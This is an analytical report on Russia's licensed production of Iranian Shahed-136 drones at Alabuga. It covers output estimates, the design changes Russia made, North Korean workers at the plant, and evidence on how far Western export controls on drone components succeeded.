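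The method relies on counts from Ukraine, a party to the war, and assumes that Russia launched every drone it built. Ukraine reports only the drones it detects, which would make the estimate too low. Decoys made to look like Shaheds would make it too high, though the researchers thought there were few before August 2024. They also credited every launch to Alabuga, although Kupol, which makes the Garpiya, produced 2,000 similar drones that year. If Ukraine counted the Garpiyas as Shaheds, Alabuga may have reached 6,000 a few months later than the Institute thought, but still well ahead of schedule.

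Serial numbers provide a partial check. A Geran-2 in a video from October 2023 carried the number 421, from which the Long War Journal deduced that Russia had assembled at least 420 since early July, or 3.5 a day. If the numbers ran in sequence and the drone was a random one, the best guess for the total is about twice as high, or seven a day, which is not far from the Institute's average of 256 a month. Kyiv Independent's *Russia ramps up production of Shahed drones, decoys at Tatarstan plant* gives CNN's totals, which are also close for 2023 (2,738 drones) but higher for 2024 (5,760 in the first nine months).

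The figures for 2025 are much larger and harder to check. In *Russia built a massive drone factory to pump out Iranian-designed drones*, Cotovio, Vandoorne and colleagues report that Ukrainian military intelligence told CNN that Alabuga was making more than 5,500 drones a month, and that the price of a drone had fallen from about $200,000 in 2022 to about $70,000. SAN's *Russia ramps up production on drones designed by Iran* reports that the factory's director, Timur Shagivaleev, claimed on state television that output was nine times the original plan, while the exact numbers remained classified. If Shagivaleev meant the rates in the Iranian contract, output would be about 1,800 to 2,000 drones a month, roughly a third of the Ukrainian figure.

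Decoys may explain much of the gap. The plant also makes the Gerbera, a decoy that costs about a tenth as much as a Geran, and the Ukrainian total may include Gerberas. All Eyes on Wagner's *Sanction Circumvention, Increased Production, Expanded and Militarised Facilities and More Foreign Labour* (2026) reports that Russian drone attacks rose above 6,000 a month in the second half of 2025, but attack counts can also include decoys. CSIS repeats the figure of 5,500 without confirming it. Its satellite images show that the factory grew from two unfinished buildings in 2021 to a complex of up to 116, but they don't show how many drones it makes each month.

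In October 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence estimated that Russia was making about 10,000 drones a month, including decoys and reconnaissance drones, according to NV's *Russia's missile stockpile steady at pre-autumn levels despite wave of strikes*. About 4,000 of these were jet-powered attack drones and 2,000 were ordinary Geran-2s. Other estimates from the same autumn are lower. *Russia Has 10,000 Attack Drones Stockpiled*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, gives 2,000 jet drones a month. ForUA's *РФ збільшує виробництво реактивних дронів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico investigation, puts capacity for all Shahed-type drones at more than 36,000 a year, or 3,000 a month.

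A fair estimate for late 2026 is therefore 3,000 to 6,000 attack drones a month, based almost entirely on Ukrainian sources. Ukraine has an interest in persuading its allies that the threat is growing, and its forecasts have sometimes been too high. At the start of the year its intelligence services expected Russia to reach 1,000 drones a day soon, as McAuliffe reported, but their October figure works out to about 330 a day. Even 3,000 a month is more than ten times the rate in the contract.

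The expansion may continue. According to *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026), leaked documents from Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, describe a larger carbon-fibre plant in Tatarstan that could provide enough fibre for another 28,000 drone bodies a year by 2029. Russia would still have to find engines and electronics for them.

### What Russia changed

Alabuga's engineers began correcting the Iranian design almost at once. They replaced unreliable Chinese electronics, changed a glue they considered defective, and redesigned the airframe with waterproofing. They wanted to apply Russian industrial methods and quality control to a drone that Iran had been making with dated techniques.

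The warheads show how much Russia's existing arms industry contributed. Alabuga had planned to make them in its own explosives plant with Iranian training, but satellite images from April 2024 showed no such plant. It had apparently ordered almost 10,000 warheads from Russian companies with decades of experience, according to Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, who relied on a third leak that they could not authenticate. One new version weighed about 90 kilograms instead of 50 and carried more than twice the explosive. It left less room for fuel, which cut the drone's range from a reported 1,350 kilometres to 650, so it suited targets nearer the front.

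Russian companies also took over production of anti-jamming units, whose antennas help the drone keep receiving satellite navigation signals when Ukraine tries to block them. Almost all the electronic components in those units still came from abroad. Artificial intelligence modules came later, also with foreign chips.

Engine production was slower. Alabuga commissioned a building for it in April 2024. By August more than 200 cars were parked outside, and Albright and Faragasso had information that recent drones had locally made engines. But they saw no sign of a foundry and suspected that another Russian company was supplying the forged metal parts.

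The jet-powered version also began with Iran. In April 2023 Iran showed an Alabuga delegation a jet variant of the Shahed, and the delegation noted that it could build the drone on the same assembly lines. Ukrainian officials reported the first Russian use of jet variants late that year. Russia then developed faster models of its own. It first used the latest, the Geran-5, in January 2026, according to Meduza's *Russia’s new jet drones are better at evading Ukrainian air defenses* (2026), which summarises reports in the Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times. The Geran-5 can reach 600 kilometres an hour, about three times the speed of the propeller version. Ukraine's Air Force counted 2,800 jet drones in August 2026. UNITED24 Media's *How Did Russia Go From Testing Jet Drones to Producing 3,000* estimates that Russia took about two and a half years to go from experiments to production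 on this scale.

The first jet engines for Russia's Geran drones came from China. Russia now makes its own version but still needs Chinese parts, according to UNITED24 Media's *Chinese Jet Engines Gave Russia’s Geran Drones a Deadlier Upgrade*. Mike Monnik, who heads the drone-analysis company DroneSec, calls the whole Russian programme "critically dependent" on Chinese components.

This dependence is compatible with the claim by many analysts and intelligence officials that Russia carries out 90 per cent of the production stages, because that figure counts steps in the work. A factory can mould the airframe, machine the engine, assemble the circuit boards and test the finished drone while importing nearly every chip. Shagivaleev made a similar distinction, perhaps without meaning to, when boasting that everything happened on site: "microelectronics are made from electric chips".

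### How the buyer outgrew the seller

Russia built roughly 6,000 drones within about two years of the first agreement, and probably overtook Iran as a producer in that time. Iran's output is secret, but the original plan called for larger-scale production than Iran had achieved, and Alabuga doubled the planned rate in 2024.

The licence shortened Russia's work. Assembling drones from kits supplied the army and gave the workers practice while the factory was still being built. The documents were often incomplete, and teachers supplied what was missing. With Mado's advice, Russia did not have to work out engine production from a sample, which its engineers had described as their most complex task. And because Iran had designed the drone around parts available on the open market, Russia already knew which parts to buy.

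A licence would have been much less useful to a country without Russia's money and industry. Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso attribute the rapid growth largely to successful purchasing in China and to the Russian companies that took over warheads and anti-jamming units. Kupol's Garpiya suggests that Russia could also have obtained a similar drone through Chinese suppliers. Nobody can say how long Russia would have needed without Iran, because Alabuga's managers turned down the one proposal to copy the drone independently.

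Western export controls could restrict the chips and machine tools, but not a licence that Iran granted to Russia. The controls would have the same gap if a sanctioned state, or one that does not enforce them, acquired a capable AI model and passed it to a partner. The partner would still need chips, as Alabuga did, and might also need teachers.

Russia saved money because it no longer had to pay Iran's price. The $70,000 that a Geran reportedly cost in 2025 is still more than Iran's stated production cost, though the Russian drone had been improved by then and neither figure comes from an independent source. Making the drones in Russia also weakened Iran's position in the deal. Russia owed Iran a final payment of $500 million once Alabuga had produced 6,000 drones, but by then Iran had little left to withhold. It is not known whether Russia paid. The Western official who spoke to CNN described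 Iran as gradually losing control of the product, while Ali Akbar Dareini, an analyst at a research centre of the Iranian president's office, called the relationship "both cooperation and competition". By September 2026 Iran was asking Russia for the latest Gerans to use in its own war, according to the Financial Times, whose sources included people close to the Kremlin.

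## North Korean workers and the drone's spread beyond Russia

Iranian engineers taught Russia to build the Shahed-136, and Russia may now be teaching North Korea. The evidence is strongest for the North Korean workers and weakens with each step toward a factory.

| Claim | Best public evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of North Koreans work in Russia, many on student visas | Visa figures, escapees' testimony, the eleven governments' monitoring report | Strong |
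| Some North Koreans work in the Alabuga zone | A Russian court record, the monitoring report | Strong for small numbers |
| Thousands of North Koreans build drones | The monitoring report, Ukrainian intelligence, new housing | Moderate |
| North Korean engineers have studied Russian production | Inference by American analysts | Weak |
| Russia agreed to help start production in North Korea | A statement by Ukraine's intelligence chief | Weak |
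| A factory in North Korea makes Shahed-type drones | None | None |

### Counting the workers

The summary of the September 2026 report by MSMT, the eleven governments' monitoring team, gave no number for drone workers. The figure of up to 25,000 comes from press accounts of the full report. Meduza, in *Up to 25,000 North Koreans may be making military drones in Russia* (2026), gave it as the number who "may be working" in drone production across Russia. A month later Cha and Kim (2026), in *Human Rights Abuses in Drone Production at Yelabuga*, a study for CSIS and the George W. Bush Institute, argued that Alabuga's labour force had become a site of human trafficking. They cited a Ukrainian estimate of up to 12,000 North Koreans there, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea could bolster drone capabilities through workers at Russian factory* (2026).

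Some headlines, including one for Euronews' *Russia recruiting up to 25,000 North Koreans to assemble drones* (2026), credited the larger figure to the United Nations. But the UN no longer does this work. The monitoring team's members set it up in 2024, after Russia blocked the renewal of a UN panel that had monitored the sanctions for 15 years. That panel included Russian and Chinese experts, so it was hard to dismiss its findings as one side's case. The new team told 35 countries about its findings before publication and gave them a chance to respond. It has high confidence in its conclusions, though it could not verify every media report it used. North Korea called the team a US-backed "ghost group", according to Hou's *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026).

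The two numbers differ partly because the 25,000 covers Russia's whole drone industry and the 12,000 covers only Alabuga. Both are upper limits, so both could be right even if the real workforce is a few thousand.

Both numbers also first appeared as plans. In June 2025 the Japanese broadcaster NHK reported that North Korea was considering sending 25,000 workers to the region. That November, Ukrainian intelligence reported that Russia planned to recruit 12,000. *Alabuga* (2025), an analysis by the North Korea website 38 North, considered the Ukrainian figure more realistic but noted in December that the deployment was still unconfirmed. By October 2026, The Korea Times had described the 12,000 as already assigned to the zone, and the headline of The Insider's *Up to 12,000 North Koreans work under conditions of forced labor* (2026) had described them as working there. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation,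 a Japanese institute, even cites satellite imagery as evidence of about 12,000 workers at the site, although such imagery cannot show nationality.

The same number was first given for planned arrivals and later for actual ones, so later writers may have repeated the original plan. Ukrainian intelligence may also have confirmed the arrivals without publishing its evidence. The monitoring team's figure of 25,000 may not be independent of NHK's, because the team uses open sources.

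In July 2025 the Institute for Science and International Security found that the zone was building housing for about 41,000 workers, and estimated that the prefabricated dormitories alone could hold up to 13,840. Alabuga's programme for recruiting young women abroad had brought in no more than about 1,000, and its students had their own dormitories, so the zone was evidently expecting workers from somewhere else. 38 North adds that the tiny rooms in the new dormitories resemble those at Chinese factories where North Koreans sleep six to a room.

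Estimates of Alabuga's housing capacity vary too much to settle the number of North Korean workers there. CSIS estimated that the finished buildings could house about 20,000 people, while All Eyes on Wagner estimated that four housing complexes could hold 71,000. If the lower estimate is right, 25,000 North Koreans could not all live at Alabuga, and that number would make sense only for the whole industry.

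Russian statistics are little help in counting North Korean workers. About 13,000 North Koreans went to Russia in 2024, nearly 8,000 of them reportedly on student visas, according to The Moscow Times (2025). Yet The Insider found that the Russian statistics agency recorded only 295 border crossings by North Koreans in the first quarter of 2025. Student visas let Russian employers describe full-time work as "practical training" and so get around the UN ban on North Korean labour.

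The Yelabuga theft case, decided on 15 October 2026, supports this picture but establishes less than the headlines suggest. il Giornale's *Costruiscono i droni di Putin* (2026), summarising NK News's examination of the court files, reports that the files describe the convicted man as a "trainee" at an unidentified company. The theft took place in a technology park inside the Alabuga zone, a few hundred metres from the drone plant.

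The job title fits the student-visa scheme, but the files do not show whether he built drones. Sokolin describes him as employed at the drone facility, which seems to be an inference from the location, though a reasonable one.

### What workers can take home

North Korea would have a financial motive to send workers even if it had no interest in the drone. MSMT estimates that North Koreans in Russia earn an average of about $7,500 a year and that the state takes 80 to 90 per cent. At those rates, 12,000 workers would bring Pyongyang $72 million to $81 million a year. North Korea earned $450 million to $800 million from all its overseas labour in 2025, and most of the workers were in China. The workers at Alabuga are therefore weak evidence that North Korea plans to acquire the drone's design.

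The choice of recruiter is more suggestive. Ukrainian intelligence reported that local Russian officials discussed the deal in late October 2025 with Jihyang Technology Trade Company. Long War Journal's *North Korean workers to make Russian drones, Ukrainian intel says* (2025) calls Jihyang one of many front-company names, and 38 North identifies the firm behind it as Green Pine Associated Corporation, a sanctioned arms exporter with links to Iranian defence companies. An ordinary labour agency could have supplied factory hands, but an arms exporter would also know which technicians to include.

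il Giornale lists the manual jobs that North Koreans reportedly do in Russian arms factories: building and painting fuselages, assembling electronic components and testing engines. Work of this kind teaches tacit knowledge. After a year on the line, a worker knows how a good joint looks, which faults keep coming back and in what order to do the steps. A North Korean plant with a few hundred returning workers could avoid many of the mistakes that Alabuga made in early 2023. It would also start from the improved Russian airframe.

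An assembly worker learns much less about tooling. He can use a mould every day without knowing how its makers designed and machined it or what tolerances they worked to. To copy the product, a factory needs either the mould itself or drawings of it and someone who can make one.

Engines are harder to learn to make. A worker who tests finished engines learns how a sound one runs, but nothing about the alloys, casting and heat treatment used to make it. Even Russia, with its large aircraft industry, relied on Iranian advice to make the engine. An outside supplier of forged parts, rather than the staff at Alabuga, may have some of the knowledge.

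Obtaining the drone's electronics is a bigger problem than learning to assemble them. A worker who solders a chip onto a circuit board does not learn who sold it or how it got past export controls. Russia imports almost all of these parts, so North Korea would need its own suppliers, or Russia would have to share parts that it also has trouble obtaining.

If 12,000 North Koreans each worked 250 twelve-hour shifts a year, they would spend 36 million hours a year at Alabuga, 60 times the hours of training in Iran's contract with Russia. But Iran's training probably taught far more about how to set up a factory, because it included managers and engineers and came with blueprints. The North Koreans reportedly live apart from other foreigners and have little contact with the outside world, which must also limit what they learn in conversation.

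A small group of engineers could therefore matter more than thousands of assemblers. CSIS sees a better-than-even chance that North Korean drone designers and engineers have visited the factory, and 38 North thinks North Korea will probably send technicians and researchers. Cha and Kim go further, writing that technicians "will return to Pyongyang with invaluable lessons". None of them identifies a delegation or a returning engineer. The judgement is plausible given how closely Russia and North Korea now cooperate, but so far it is based on opportunity and motive.

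Export controls can do little here, as with Iran's licence, because no Western exporter takes part. The UN ban on North Korean labour applies, but Russia would have to enforce it. Cha and Kim recommend sanctions on the front companies and schools involved in the recruitment, and a UN-backed team to investigate Alabuga. Sanctions might make recruitment harder. An investigation would need access to a Russian arms factory, which Russia is unlikely to grant.

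North Korea's programmers abroad are a closer parallel for AI than its factory workers. The country's IT workers in Russia and China may earn up to $10,000 a month each, according to MSMT, about 16 times the average for a North Korean labourer in Russia. A programmer hired by a software company can see source code and may be able to copy it, whereas a worker who paints fuselages cannot take a mould home. A well-placed employee could therefore probably take more from an AI developer than the drone factory's workers could take from the factory.

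### The reported plan for a North Korean factory

In June 2025 Kyrylo Budanov, then head of Ukrainian military intelligence, said that Russia had agreed to help North Korea start producing Shahed-type drones on its own territory. Militarnyi's *DPRK Plans to Send Thousands of Workers to Russia to Produce Drones* linked his statement to reports that North Korea might supply labour in exchange for Russia training drone workers and operators.

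By early December 2026, there was no public evidence that such a factory existed. Budanov was in a position to know about an agreement, but he also had a reason to publicise one, since Ukraine wanted South Korea and other countries to see the war as a threat to themselves. Even if there was an agreement, that would not show that production had begun.

Russia was using its own copies about eight months after its first agreement with Iran. At that pace, a North Korean project would have produced drones within eighteen months of Budanov's statement. Pyongyang likes to show new weapons at parades and in state media, so the absence of such a display makes a large programme on the Russian model less likely. It is little evidence against a small workshop, which North Korea could put inside an existing arms plant or underground. Analysts found and followed Alabuga with the help of leaked documents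 and Russian publicity.

North Korea is certainly building attack drones of some kind. Its involvement with drones goes back to the 1970s, and in November 2024 Kim Jong Un ordered higher production of "suicide drones". Outside analysts thought the models shown in state media that August looked more like Israel's Harop and Russia's Lancet than the Shahed. According to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean research body, believes that North Korea has begun mass production. The foundation also mentions reports of Russian support for Shahed-derived drones in North Korea. The institute's assessment does not confirm Budanov's claim, because the drones being mass-produced could be any of several models.

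North Korean soldiers may also have brought back knowledge of how to plan drone strikes and get past air defences, which North Korea could apply to whatever drones it can build. CSIS refers to incomplete reports that troops sent to fight Ukraine carried out drone attacks, though nobody knows whether they used the Shahed.

### Iran, the Houthis and the American copy

Some of what Russia learned may be going back to Iran. CSIS believes Iran is gaining combat data for its own designs by observing what works against Ukraine's air defences. Iran can do part of this without Russian help, because Ukrainian officials and independent researchers publish a good deal about drone wreckage.

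In September 2026, Iran reportedly asked for the latest Gerans, which suggests that it wanted the Russian improvements and did not yet have enough of them. Even if Russia sent Iran the drawings for a jet-powered Geran or a better anti-jamming unit, Iran would still have to get the Chinese engine parts and foreign chips that go into them.

The Houthis have had their version of the drone since at least 2021. A movement with no aircraft industry can evidently launch such drones and probably assemble them, but the Houthis still seem to depend on Iran for supplies. In July 2025, according to US Central Command, Yemeni forces opposed to the Houthis seized more than 750 tons of Iranian munitions and equipment, including hundreds of drone engines. Iran would have had little reason to risk shipping so many engines if the Houthis could make them in quantity.

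The United States developed a drone similar to the Shahed without a licence or Iranian training. According to American officials, engineers studied a captured Shahed, and SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, produced the new drone, called LUCAS, at a cost of about $35,000 each. The Pentagon displayed it in July 2025. By December, Central Command had a squadron of the drones in the Middle East, and it used them against Iran in the war that began in February 2026.

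The American copy shows that a competent aircraft company can work out the design from an example. It is much weaker evidence of how a sanctioned state would fare, because SpektreWorks could legally order every chip, engine and machine tool that Alabuga had to obtain through intermediaries. The Houthis, by contrast, have the design and a willing supplier but little industry, and they still need the supplier to keep sending engines.

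North Korea falls between the two. A country that builds ballistic missiles can probably mould an airframe and make a warhead for a slow propeller drone, even without workers returning from Alabuga. It would struggle more to find thousands of engines and sets of electronics. Kupol, the Russian maker of the Garpiya, bought its engines in China, and North Korea might try the same. Such shipments would be better evidence that North Korea is building Shaheds than another estimate of how many of its workers are in Russia.

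## The controls on drone parts since 2022 and what they achieved

Iran, Russia and North Korea can pass designs and training to one another, but none of them makes most of the drone's electronics, so Western governments have tried to cut off the parts. Since 2022 they have extended their export controls from advanced military technology to ordinary engines, chips and navigation modules. Over the same period, Russia went from making no Shaheds to making several thousand a month. Wreckage and trade records suggest that the controls made parts more expensive and moved much of the trade to China, but there is no public evidence that they ever halted production at Alabuga.

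### Why the missile rules missed the drone

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which dates from 1987, has two categories. Members should normally refuse to export anything in Category I, which covers missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members largely decide for themselves whether to export items in Category II, which includes some advanced components and drones that have the same range but carry less. The Shahed-136 is in Category II because its payload is too small for Category I.

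That classification did not stop Iran from selling the drone to Russia. Iran is not a member of the regime, though Russia joined in 1995. A UN resolution restricted some of Iran's drone exports until October 2023, and Britain, France and the United States said the deliveries to Russia violated it.

Many of the parts came from companies in countries that belong to the regime, but the vast majority of those parts fall below its technical thresholds, according to the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control's *Clipping Tehran's Wings* (2023), which reports the findings of a November 2022 expert panel. The thresholds cover components that perform unusually well. A missile that navigates by inertial sensors alone needs very accurate ones, because small errors build up over a long flight. The Shahed can correct those errors with satellite signals, so cheaper sensors are good enough, and Russia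 can make up for misses by launching more drones. American rules on data-centre AI chips also use performance thresholds, and could have the same weakness wherever cheaper hardware is good enough.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a similar agreement among 42 countries on conventional arms and dual-use goods, also does not cover many of the parts. Both agreements are hard to amend because members decide by consensus and Russia belongs to both.

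Britain has controlled exports of ordinary aircraft parts to Iran since the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s. The rule covers aircraft engines, navigation equipment and much else, but not general-purpose electronics. In *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, the export-control consultant David Hayes (2025) explains that companies often overlook the rule because it applies only to Iran. A company that doesn't trade with Iran has no reason to pay for recording which of its products are affected, so its customers have no way of knowing that they are not allowed to resell those products there.

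### Lists of ordinary parts

After the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition that now has 39 members restricted exports to Russia. The coalition includes the United States, the EU countries, Japan and South Korea, but not China, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates.

The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain also drew up a Common High Priority List of the goods that Russia's arms industry most needs, with 50 customs codes in four tiers. Integrated circuits are in the top tier, followed by wireless and satellite-navigation electronics, then other electronic and mechanical components, and finally production equipment such as computer-controlled machine tools. The list is guidance on which goods exporters and customs officers should check most closely, and other laws already restrict those goods. Hayes reports that British authorities have nevertheless used it for enforcement, by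 asking exporters to prove that they checked their buyers and threatening to prosecute them under the Russia sanctions.

The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, put a foreign direct product rule for Iran into effect on 24 February 2023 (BIS, 2023). Such rules extend American controls to goods that foreign companies make abroad with American technology or software, and the United States also uses them for data-centre AI chips. The Iran rule covers certain engines, navigation equipment and electronics that exporters could previously sell to most destinations without a licence. BIS added more electronic components that May. Exporters also need a licence to send the listed goods to Russia or Belarus (The National Law Review).

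The European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2023/1529* (2023) followed in July. It bans direct and indirect sales to Iran of listed drones, propulsion and navigation items and electronic components. By January 2026 the European Union (2026) had extended the ban to missile goods. The regulation's definition of technical assistance includes training and spoken advice, so its drafters were aware of tacit knowledge.

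These lists made direct sales much easier to police, because an exporter who ships a listed chip to Iran or Russia needs a licence whatever the buyer says about its use. The lists help much less when the exporter believes the chip is going to a factory in Shenzhen.

### The parts in the wreckage

The study that includes Hayes's analysis also contains the best public evidence on the drones' components. The IISS published it in September 2025 with Conflict Armament Research, whose investigators photograph weapons in Ukraine, record the markings on each part and ask the manufacturer to identify the buyer. They have documented well over 12,000 components since the invasion and had sent more than 1,500 tracing requests by April 2025.

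The investigators identified the brand of more than 1,400 components in 20 Shahed-136s and Russian variants. All but 15 came from companies based outside Russia and Iran. In a wider sample of 3,211 components, about 36 per cent of those in Russian missiles were Russian, compared with 7 per cent of those in drones.

In one Kh-69 cruise missile that Russia assembled in the spring of 2024, 29 per cent of the components made in 2021 were Russian, compared with 90 per cent of those made in 2023. This suggests that Russia replaced imports very quickly, but shipping times may explain some of the increase, because many foreign chips made in 2023 would not yet have arrived when the missile was assembled.

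The investigators also compared the parts with the control lists. Very few of the Shahed components met the missile regime's thresholds, but the priority list covered more than 90 per cent of the parts in a sample of drones and missiles. So by 2024 governments had identified the right goods but still could not keep them out of the drones.

Investigators who traced the parts found no evidence that manufacturers had sold directly to the weapons programmes since the invasion. The parts were usually diverted after the manufacturers had sold them, and many traces led to the same few large distributors. KB Navis, a Russian maker of satellite-navigation units for missiles, stopped buying in Europe immediately after February 2022 and bought much more from a company in China. Parts can also reach weapons quickly. On 22 April 2023, Ukrainians recovered an Iranian Shahed containing a voltage converter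 that a Chinese company had made about 14 weeks earlier, in mid-January.

Drone wreckage is limited evidence of how well the controls worked. A brand name does not show where a chip was made, and manufacturers confirmed that some of the parts were counterfeit. A recovered part also does not always show that current controls failed. The investigators traced a Japanese component in a Shahed from 2023 to a batch that went to Hong Kong in 2017, when its buyer was not under sanctions. Wreckage also cannot show which purchases the controls prevented, so researchers have to use trade records to find out how much the controls kept out.

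### How far imports fell

The most careful trade study, *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), uses individual Russian customs records up to the end of 2023. It compares the change in imports of sanctioned goods with the change in imports of unsanctioned ones, so that wartime disruption affecting both cancels out. Imports of sanctioned goods from sanctioning countries fell by 55 per cent relative to other imports. Imports of the same products from countries friendly to Russia rose by nearly 150 per cent, which made up for about half the loss.

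Three other studies measure the same trade differently. The Kyiv School of Economics' *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) adds up the exports to Russia that Russia's trading partners report. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) counts the products for which other suppliers fully replaced what sanctioning countries used to sell. *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia* (Ito, 2026) looks at goods that the EU stopped selling to Russia.

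| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | All sanctioned products, from every supplier, to the end of 2023 | Down 27 per cent relative to unsanctioned products |
| Egorov and colleagues | Critical weapons components named by Ukrainian intelligence | No significant fall |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Dollar value of priority-list goods | Down by more than half |
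| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Priority-list products, 2021 to 2023 | Other suppliers fully replaced 73 per cent of them |
| Ito | Lost EU sales of goods with military uses | Friendly countries made up half in 2022 and nearly all of the next year's reduction |

Some of these results look contradictory but may be compatible. Emlinger and Lefebvre give every product the same weight, while Risinger and Hilgenstock add up the dollar value of trade, so they can both be right if Russia replaced the goods in many small categories and lost those in a few large ones. Ito measures changes from one year to the next, so the gap that opened in 2022 may have remained even though it stopped growing. The studies also use different data. Companies that fear sanctions have reason to hide their sales to Russia, and Risinger and Hilgenstock have no figures from the Emirates, though they estimate that their data cover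 about 97 per cent of the trade.

Egorov and colleagues found that the value of Russia's imports of critical components, the category that matters most for drones, may even have risen. They conclude that Russia kept its access to these parts, though wartime demand may have hidden some effect of the sanctions. Russia seems to have given weapons makers priority for scarce parts, which would leave other companies to bear most of the shortage. Companies that had imported the sanctioned goods before the war lost 14 per cent of their revenue, and those in science and technology lost about 20 per cent. Companies with military contracts lost about as much as the rest, so the defence industry was not fully protected, but the study does not give separate results for drone makers.

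China's share of Russia's priority-list imports rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to 75–85 per cent, but it is less clear how many of these goods were made in China. Using Russian customs records, which give both the country of origin and the country of shipment, Egorov and colleagues found that rerouting explained almost the entire rise in imports from countries friendly to Russia, and that about two thirds of the rise consisted of goods made in sanctioning countries. Ito found only limited evidence of rerouting, but looked at goods from the EU and did not examine Hong Kong, an important route for chips. According to Risinger and Hilgenstock, Hong Kong took over the coalition's sales of processors and some other integrated circuits. China itself supplied 95 per cent of Russia's reported imports of static converters, which change electrical current from one form to another, in 2025.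 Western governments have some influence over the chips passing through Hong Kong, but very little over converters made in China.

### Higher prices and secondary sanctions

Economists at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of sanctioned goods rose even when Russia bought them from countries that had not imposed sanctions (Korhonen and Simola, 2025, *From sanctions to price surges*). Between 2021 and 2024, the price of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87 per cent for Russian buyers and by 9 per cent for buyers elsewhere (The Moscow Times, 2026, *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*). Russia spent 76 per cent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13 per cent fewer (Ma, 2025, *Despite their ‘no limits’ friendship, Russia is paying a nearly 90% markup*).

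Risinger and Hilgenstock give a much larger figure. They found that in 2025 Russia paid China about four times as much for priority-list goods as China's other customers did, a premium of about 300 per cent. But the premium on all of Russia's purchases, measured against the world price, has been below 50 per cent for most of the war. The comparison with the world price is probably a better measure of the controls' burden, because China's other customers may buy cheaper models, and in 2021 Russia was already paying more than they were. The researchers warn that their results depend heavily on the method, and they do not claim that sanctions caused the premium.

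Part of the price increase compensates suppliers for risk. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) found that Turkish companies sold much more to Russia at higher prices and increasingly demanded payment in advance. Emlinger and Lefebvre attribute most of the general rise in Russia's import prices to suppliers raising their profit margins after Western competitors left.

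Secondary sanctions are meant to stop such suppliers by threatening companies and banks in third countries with the loss of American business if they deal with the sanctioned party. In December 2023, 22 months after the invasion, President Biden authorised them against foreign banks that handle payments for Russia's military industry. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the Chinese premium afterwards. This is weak evidence that the threat failed, because the premium reflects only completed sales, and a bank that refuses a payment may prevent the sale.

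Sanctions on individual companies have a poorer record. The United States sanctioned Mado, the Iranian engine maker, in October 2021. A year later, the Wisconsin Project's panel knew of no public evidence that this had hindered the company. Morion, a Russian company whose oscillators are in several Russian missiles and drones, kept importing components through a Chinese intermediary after the United States and the EU had sanctioned it. When the United States sanctioned the Chinese maker of the Garpiya's engine, another supplier took over. Threatening banks with sanctions may be more effective, because it is easier to set up a trading company than to find a bank willing to risk its access to dollars.

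### Denial, delay, cost and quality

Controls can deny a weapons maker a part, delay it, raise its price or force the maker to accept a worse one. The evidence for higher prices is strong. The price studies disagree about the size of the increase, but all of them find one for the goods that matter most.

There is little evidence that controls kept drone makers from getting the parts they needed. Russia could still get the ordinary electronics in a Shahed, and its imports of computer-controlled machine tools and their parts rose under sanctions, though at a high price. Controls more plausibly limited access to advanced equipment. In 2022 the panel noted that Iran did not seem to have fielded a drone that a pilot could control by satellite from hundreds of miles away, although the United States had flown such drones for decades. It listed satellite data links, high-resolution sensors, defences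 against electronic warfare and efficient engines as technologies where controls could still hold Iran back. Controls could soon no longer deny Russia jet engines, because China supplied them.

The trade figures also suggest that the controls delayed Russia's imports by about a year. Countries friendly to Russia replaced only half of the EU's lost sales in 2022, and Chinese exports of priority-list goods did not rise sharply until 2023. That delay would have mattered to many Russian factories, but it may not have mattered much to Alabuga, which began work in 2023 and had access to Iran's suppliers. The known causes of Alabuga's early delays were bureaucracy and missing documents, not a chip embargo.

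Evidence on quality is mostly indirect. Emlinger and Lefebvre found that before the war, goods from the countries that later imposed sanctions cost on average 78 per cent more than goods from other countries, and they infer that Russia's new suppliers sold lower-quality products. Lower wages in the other countries could also explain part of the difference. More direct evidence comes from the counterfeit parts in the wreckage and the unreliable Chinese electronics that Alabuga's engineers had to replace. Despite any problems these parts caused, the drones became faster and harder to jam over the following years.

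### Would Russia have built more drones without the controls?

The controls may have had an effect even though output rose, because Russia might have built even more drones without them. Egorov and colleagues could compare sanctioned goods with unsanctioned ones, but nobody can observe how much Alabuga would have produced without the controls, and there is no similar factory with free access to the same parts to compare it with.

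A rough calculation shows how strongly the effect of the controls on drone output depends on the price premium. If a Geran costs $70,000, Russia makes 3,000 a month and the electronics in each would cost $10,000 at normal prices, a 50 per cent premium adds $5,000 to the price of each drone. The $10,000 is invented, because no public source gives a reliable parts bill. Without that premium, the same budget would buy about 230 more drones a month. If the premium were 300 per cent, removing it would buy about 2,250 more. These estimates hold only if money limits production. If the factory is short of workers or engines instead, cheaper chips would add few drones or none.

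Critics call the controls a failure because the weapons kept coming, and they are right if the purpose was to stop the Shahed. Russia built far more drones than its contract with Iran called for, new Chinese-made parts reached drones within months, and Russia protected its supply of critical components. Conflict Armament Research concludes that sanctions mainly moved Russia's purchases to countries outside the coalition.

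Defenders of the controls reply that they were never meant to cut off supply completely. According to Emlinger and Lefebvre, restrictions imposed by only some countries can raise the price of most goods but cannot reasonably be expected to block them. Simola (2026) similarly argues in *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* that sanctions have raised Russia's costs and could be tighter, but cannot replace support for Ukraine's defence. Defenders can also point to late and patchy enforcement. The American and European lists of drone parts for Iran came only in 2023, after Russia had signed its contract, and the threat to foreign banks came at the end of that year.

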